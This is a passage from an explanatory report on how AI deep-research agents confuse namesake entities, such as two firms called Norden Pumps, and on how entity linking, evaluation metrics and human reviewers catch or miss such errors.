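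At a rate of 2%, a report that cites 79 pages, like the median report in Pykälä and Kaski's test, would have one or two wrong links. But that rate comes from two errors in a sample of 100, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. More than 90% of the entries have a name that no other entry shares, so many of the sampled merges were probably easy. Telling apart two pump manufacturers called Norden would be harder. But a company filing gives a linker far more information than the single fact that GPTKB 2.0 starts from.

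The choice of model also matters. On 100 test cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini each made one mistake, while the smaller GPT-5-nano made 14.

Even imperfect linking is much better than relying on names. When Hu and colleagues identified each thing by name alone, their database listed 365 members of the eurozone. With linking, it listed 30, and the true number is 21.

Linking can also improve the check that follows it. In *GPTKB 2.0*, a language model judged facts from the database using web searches. It marked 92.8% of them true and 0.5% false when it had the subject's name and a description, compared with 80.0% true and 7.7% false when it had only the name. Some of that difference may be bias, since a language model also wrote the descriptions.

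The database's website has a tool that links names in a user's text. In one text that mentions Mercury twice, it links one mention to the planet and the other to the Roman god, although the planet is the more common meaning. It can also report that there is no match, and it shows the candidates it rejected. Both features would be useful in a checker, because a linker that must always return a match will tend to return a namesake.

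### What evaluations of deep research agents count

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the errors in deep research reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types, a scheme called DEFT. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 types, only three of which concern the content of research reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses four types for the sentences that agents write and traces each error to the agent that introduced it.

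None of these lists counts wrong-entity errors separately, and neither does the one by Zhan and colleagues. A chapter about the wrong firm could end up in any of these categories, or in none:

| Evaluation | Nearest category | How common it was | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | Failure to understand requirements | 10.6% of failures | Any misreading of the request |
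| The same | Information handling deficiency | 2.3% of failures | Any failure to use an important source properly |
| Yu and colleagues | Goal drifting | 51 and 7 of 100 reports, for two agents | Tangents and ignored formatting instructions |
| Zhan and colleagues | Restriction neglect | 4% to 28% of the conditions in a request | Any condition that the agent ignored |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Hallucination | 31% of the errors in one system's reports | Anything that the agent's inputs don't support |

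DEFT classifies one wrong-domain error as an "information handling deficiency", a broader category that does not distinguish it from simply overlooking a good source. An agent had to estimate the size of China's urban rail market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which a train draws current. It assumed that a metro train needs new strips six times a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The agent had also found and cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but used no figure from it. The error affects every number that the agent calculated from the assumption.

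The check for restriction neglect comes closest to testing whether the text describes the right company, because "of Aarhus" is a condition in the request. But Zhan and colleagues look for restriction neglect in the agent's plans and searches, so an agent that searched for "Norden Pumps Aarhus accounts" would pass even if the search returned the Leeds filings.

### Citation scores and namesakes

Many evaluations also score how well the citations support the text. DEFT's authors use a measure called citation accuracy. A language model lists each statement in a report with the web address it cites, then judges whether the page supports the statement. If $T$ is the set of research tasks, $N_{u,t}$ is the number of different pairs of statement and address in the report on task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ is the number of those pairs that the page supports, then:

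$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

This formula, like FActScore's, has no term for the intended referent. In the Norden Pumps report, the 40 claims in chapter 4 add 40 to both the numerator and the denominator, so they raise the report's score if any claim elsewhere is unsupported.

Whether a sentence passes depends on how fully it identifies its subject. "The company employs sixty people" passes if the Leeds filing gives that number. "Norden Pumps of Aarhus employs sixty people" should fail because the filing has an address in Leeds, but it will fail only if the judge treats the city as part of the claim. As with claims rewritten to include more detail, such a judge would also reject some correct sentences about the Aarhus firm because their sources don't repeat the city. Report writers could therefore score higher by leaving out the words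 that identify the company.

Tracing errors to their origin doesn't solve this. Hirsch and colleagues start from sentences in the final report that fail the citation check, but the sentences in chapter 4 pass it. Their test of a single agent also assumes that the agent's input was correct. If one agent fetched the Leeds filings and the others summarised them accurately, no agent would get the blame.

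Their results suggest linking each document before an agent combines it with others, because it is much harder to separate two firms afterwards. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, excerpts from a single document had a mistake rate of 3.8%, compared with 62.0% for summaries of several documents. Part of the gap is because copying an excerpt is easier than writing a summary, but in MS-Agent, another system, summaries of single documents had a rate of only 0.9%. These rates include unsupported statements and lost citations as well as mix-ups.

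Hirsch and colleagues also changed AI-Q so that the agent writing the report received the original excerpts instead of other agents' notes. The share of sentences with proper support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but with standard errors of about four points, the increase could be due to chance. The change also helps a checker, because each excerpt comes from one document with one subject.

### When linking isn't enough

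People and companies with little online presence are the hardest to link. Of 1,000 entries that Hu and colleagues sampled from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, the public database that many linkers use. People could verify on the web that 90.5% of these missing subjects were real, compared with 96.0% in a sample from all of GPTKB 2.0. Even these were subjects that a language model could generate statements about. A plumber or a retired teacher may have no entry anywhere, while a footballer with the same name has hundreds of pages.

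In that case the linker should return "no match", and the user has to supply identifying details, such as an employer, a town or a year of birth. Removing the flagged sources may leave only enough material for half a page, which is still better than thirty pages about the footballer.

A source can also be a blend itself. Suppose a trade directory lists the Aarhus firm's address and registration number next to the Leeds firm's revenue. The registration number matches, so a linker accepts the whole page, and a checker finds support for the wrong revenue. Linking each passage separately helps only if the passage with the revenue has its own key. Otherwise someone has to compare the revenue with the Aarhus firm's own accounts. Such pages may become more common as people publish text written by language models. In AmbigDocs, language models merged people with the same name in many of their answers.

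The linker's reference database can contain the same fault. GPTKB 2.0 merged the two Eleonora Gonzagas in one fact, so anyone who relied on it would connect the empress with a duke who died before she was born. A checker that used the database would accept a biography with the same mistake.

A mixed-up source looks more reliable when other sites copy it. If five websites repeat the trade directory's revenue figure, an agent finds six pages that agree and one set of accounts that doesn't. Zhan and colleagues found that agents tend to favour the larger group. They grouped retrieved passages by content and compared groups of similar relevance. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. The difference is modest, but it appeared in all six systems.

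A checker should therefore count the six pages as one source. Identical wording, the same spelling mistake or the same outdated address can reveal copying, and a link to the directory makes it obvious. If the pages don't show where they got the figure, the accounts filed under DK-4471 should outweigh them, however many there are.

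## Human review of long documents

Linking documents to companies still requires a person to find out which firm a journalist meant by "Norden Pumps", and someone usually reads the finished report before acting on it. Whether that reader notices a frame-level error depends on what they know and what material they have to check it against.

### Three kinds of reviewer

A *text-only reader* has only the report. A *source checker* also has the user's request and the cited documents. A *subject expert* already knows the company, person or field.

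| Error | Text-only reader | Source checker | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Usually has no cue | Can see it if the request and the sources contain identity keys | Can see it if they know which subject the user meant |
| Blend | Sees it only if the facts clash | Can see it by asking whom each source is about | Recognises facts that belong to someone else |
| Wrong-domain text | Sees it only if a word looks out of place | Can see it if the sources name their field or country | Recognises another field's rules |

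Readers who don't have the sources find errors by noticing something that doesn't fit, such as a senator whose terms are a century apart. The Leeds report has no such inconsistency, because all its claims fit one real company. The people who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert were probably in a similar position, since nothing about a musician's career rules out a criminal record.

The other two reviewers can also miss the error. A source checker may confirm that the cited filing supports every sentence without ever looking at the registration number on its first page. A subject expert who has worked for the Leeds firm for twenty years would find the Leeds report excellent, unless they also saw the request.

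### How AmbigBio's annotators worked

Chiang and Lee's fact-checkers worked first as text-only readers and then as source checkers. For each biography, they followed these steps:

1. They read the text and counted the people it seemed to describe, ignoring anything they already knew and without looking up the name.
2. They linked each apparent person to one of the Wikipedia pages supplied.
3. They marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using only that person's page.
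4. If a fact was not supported, they looked for it on the pages of the other people with the same name.

In the Hanley biography, the annotator counts one person and sees nothing wrong. If they then link him to the swimmer, they find no support for the death in 1970. In the last step, they find that death on the football figure's page, which lets them distinguish a mix-up from an invention. The order of the steps also matters, because an annotator who opened both pages first would know there were two Hanleys and might read the text as if it described both.

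Two people annotated the same ten texts from each model, which gave these rates of agreement, in percent:

| Model | Number of people in the text | Labels for the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b-chat | 90 | 74.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 90 | 85.3 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 84.2 |

Each model had only ten texts, so 90% agreement means the annotators disagreed on one text. Agreement on the facts was lowest for Llama, whose texts also had the lowest D-FActScore. A possible reason is that two annotators who link a blended text to different men will disagree about most of its facts.

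Annotators took three to five minutes to check a biography with about 21 facts, and were paid two dollars for each one. Their conditions were unusually favourable, because the instructions warned them that the AI sometimes mixed people up and they received the page of every person the biography might be about. Someone reviewing a company report may not know that there is a second company it could be confused with.

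### Judging parts or the whole

Reviewers can rate a longer text as a whole or judge it piece by piece. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. When three reviewers each gave a story summary one score out of 100, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they instead marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful and the researchers averaged the marks, the average standard deviation fell to 6.8 points. For the article summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

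When reviewers judged only a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but reviewers' scores varied 30% to 40% more. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial review may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. Ranking summaries is also easier than deciding whether a particular report is safe to use.

In another test, they planted wrong names and negations in 50 clauses and adjusted the surrounding text to keep each summary internally consistent. Reviewers who had the source judged these and 50 unaltered clauses with 93% accuracy, at a median of 41 seconds per clause. People can therefore find errors that cause no contradiction, provided they have the right source. But each planted error affected only one clause, so the test doesn't show how well reviewers recognise a text that is wrong throughout.

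Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not improve accuracy, even when the researchers picked the sentences by hand. Almost all the reviewers they questioned said they had to read the whole source. One explained that the highlights often mixed up similar objects from different parts of the source, so a reviewer who sees only excerpts could miss that a text has blended them.

### Readers who know the book

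Paying people to read the whole source is expensive when the source is a novel. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues reduced this cost by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. These readers judged 3,158 claims from five models' summaries of 26 recent books. Reviewing the claims for each book took about 11 hours and cost 200 dollars.

For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3%. Most claims were faithful, so two readers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

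These readers were subject experts, and they noticed when a summary attached real events to the wrong name. One complained that the statements about "Clair", who was not a character in the book, were "factual, but of Charlie not Clair". Some summaries confused characters with people named in the front or back pages, such as those the author thanks. For four of the five models, material from these pages distorted 19% to 35% of the summaries, though not always by confusing names.

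Automatic raters did much worse at finding unfaithful claims. The best, Claude 3 Opus, read the entire book for each claim and had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that a rater finds with the share of its flagged claims that are in fact unfaithful. Confusion between characters caused 12.8% of its mistakes, claims about non-narrative matters caused 23.1%, and common-sense judgments caused 20.5%.

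GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 when given the whole book and 26 when given only the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence. Kim and colleagues note that the quotations often used "he" or "she" where the claim used a name. Newer models probably do better, but an excerpt that doesn't identify its subject would still be poor evidence.

### How accurately experts check AI research reports

Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee accurate checking. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists and had AI agents write reports on the specialists' own research questions. Each specialist checked the reports they felt most confident about. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which the researchers had altered to make them wrong.

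Without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the claims were correct, so at most 23 of the mistakes were rejections of correct claims, and the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

One planted error resembles a small blend. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped the names of two real papers, so that each was credited with the other's finding. The 60.8% figure covers every type of planted error, so it doesn't show how often specialists caught such swaps. A whole chapter about the wrong company might be easier to notice, but this study didn't test that.

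The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasons from AI checkers and decided whether to change their own judgments. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

Huang and colleagues also report that correct AI verdicts led the specialists to fix their mistakes on 22.4% of the claims, while wrong ones misled them on 2.8%. These figures apparently come from the first of these rounds, which raised accuracy to about 80%. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the AI checker were both wrong, so the mistake remained after review. A mistake could also remain if neither noticed that a filing came from Leeds.

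Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims. In a pilot, reviewers' attention faded over long sessions, and specialists were slower and less accurate when working outside their own field, even in neighbouring ones. A second reviewer from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without improving accuracy.

Annotators can agree closely even on very long material. Two annotators audited 20 research-agent runs for Zhan and colleagues, about 8,800 small units in total, and reached a kappa of 0.83 before they discussed their differences. But high agreement doesn't show that reviewers used the right source, because two people who compare the same sentence with the same wrong filing will also agree.

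What reviewers look for matters as much as their expertise. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who only checks whether a number appears in the agent's files will miss almost all of these errors. To catch them, the reviewer has to trace each number to the result the paper says it describes. Failing to trace a number doesn't prove it is wrong, since most of the claims the study's checker couldn't certify were traceable.

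### Citations and explanations can lower vigilance

Citations make a chatbot's answer easier to check, but readers rarely check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random links taken from other participants' questions, though relevant links raised it more. Participants checked the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%.

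Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the study can't show whether low trust caused the checking or resulted from it. They had nothing at stake, so a professional reviewer would probably check more often.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether different kinds of help affect people's ability to catch errors. They asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person received the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or an AI explanation of the answer.

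| Help | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% | 25 |

The rates for wrong answers caught are estimates calculated from the previous two columns and the 30% share. The explanation made people much worse at catching wrong answers, which is a reviewer's main job. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the correct answers. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation.

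The passages worked well here because they all came from the right article. A search for passages matching a sentence about the Leeds firm would probably return that firm's filings and make the sentence look correct.

Neither experiment varied fluency alone, so they don't show whether fluent prose by itself makes readers less careful. The AI explanations were fluent, but the model that wrote them had also been told to justify the answer, and that instruction could account for their effect.

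### Reviewing a 100-page report

Suppose a report on Norden Pumps of Aarhus has ten chapters, each with ten pages and 70 claims. Nine chapters describe the right firm, but one describes the Leeds firm, and every claim in that chapter matches the Leeds filing it cites.

Checking all 700 claims would take about eight hours at the 41 seconds per clause in Krishna and colleagues' test. It could take much longer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people who checked data-driven articles reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, a rate that would require about 47 hours. Many reviewers would therefore check only part of the report:

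| Design | Chance of reaching the wrong chapter | What the reviewer finds there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random sentences, each compared with its cited page | 88% | True sentences with good support |
| Two random chapters, read in full with the request and sources | 20% | The wrong firm, if the reviewer compares identity keys |
| Identity check of five random chapters | 50% | The wrong registration number |
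| Identity check of all ten chapters | 100% | The wrong registration number |

One sentence in ten comes from the wrong chapter, so a random sample of 20 sentences has about an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of including at least one of them. With 40 sentences, the chance rises to 98.5%. But a reviewer who sees only "Revenue rose by 8%" and a filing that confirms the 8% will mark the sentence as supported. That verdict is correct, but it doesn't reveal the problem with the chapter, and checking more sentences the same way won't either.

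Huang and colleagues found a real example of this problem in another fact-checking collection, which labelled "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true. The date is right for the Japanese company, but the Lawson name goes back to an American dairy store from 1939, and the sentence doesn't specify which is meant.

For their own study, Huang and colleagues sampled important claims and claims an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. This is a sensible way to find wrong details, but it would make reviewers less likely to check the Leeds chapter if the checker found support for everything in it.

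An identity check asks which company the chapter and its sources describe. If a reviewer picks five of the ten chapters at random, the chance of including the wrong one is:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{126}{252} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Checking all ten always includes it. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the wrong firm every time. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the chances of finding the error fall to 45% and 90%.

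Checking one source per chapter is enough only if the whole chapter is about one firm. If 30% of a chapter's many sources concern Leeds, checking one at random will catch the mix-up 30% of the time, and checking three will catch it about 66% of the time. Identifying every cited document is safer. At a minute each, 80 documents take 80 minutes, while checking every claim takes at least eight hours.

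The identity check should therefore come first and cover the whole report. The reviewer can then use the remaining time to check a sample of claims or read the most important chapters in full, because the identity check won't find a wrong date in a chapter about the right firm.

Reviewing in the order that AmbigBio's annotators used could also help. The reviewer would cover the report's headings, write down which company each chapter and its sources seem to describe, and only then read the request. That would keep a heading like "Norden Pumps of Aarhus" from influencing the reviewer's answer, although none of these studies tested this method on long reports.

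*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends keeping a record of who decided what, because a passed check confirms only what was checked, not the author's claim. For an identity check, one line per chapter would be enough, giving the company's name, its registration number and the reviewer's initials.
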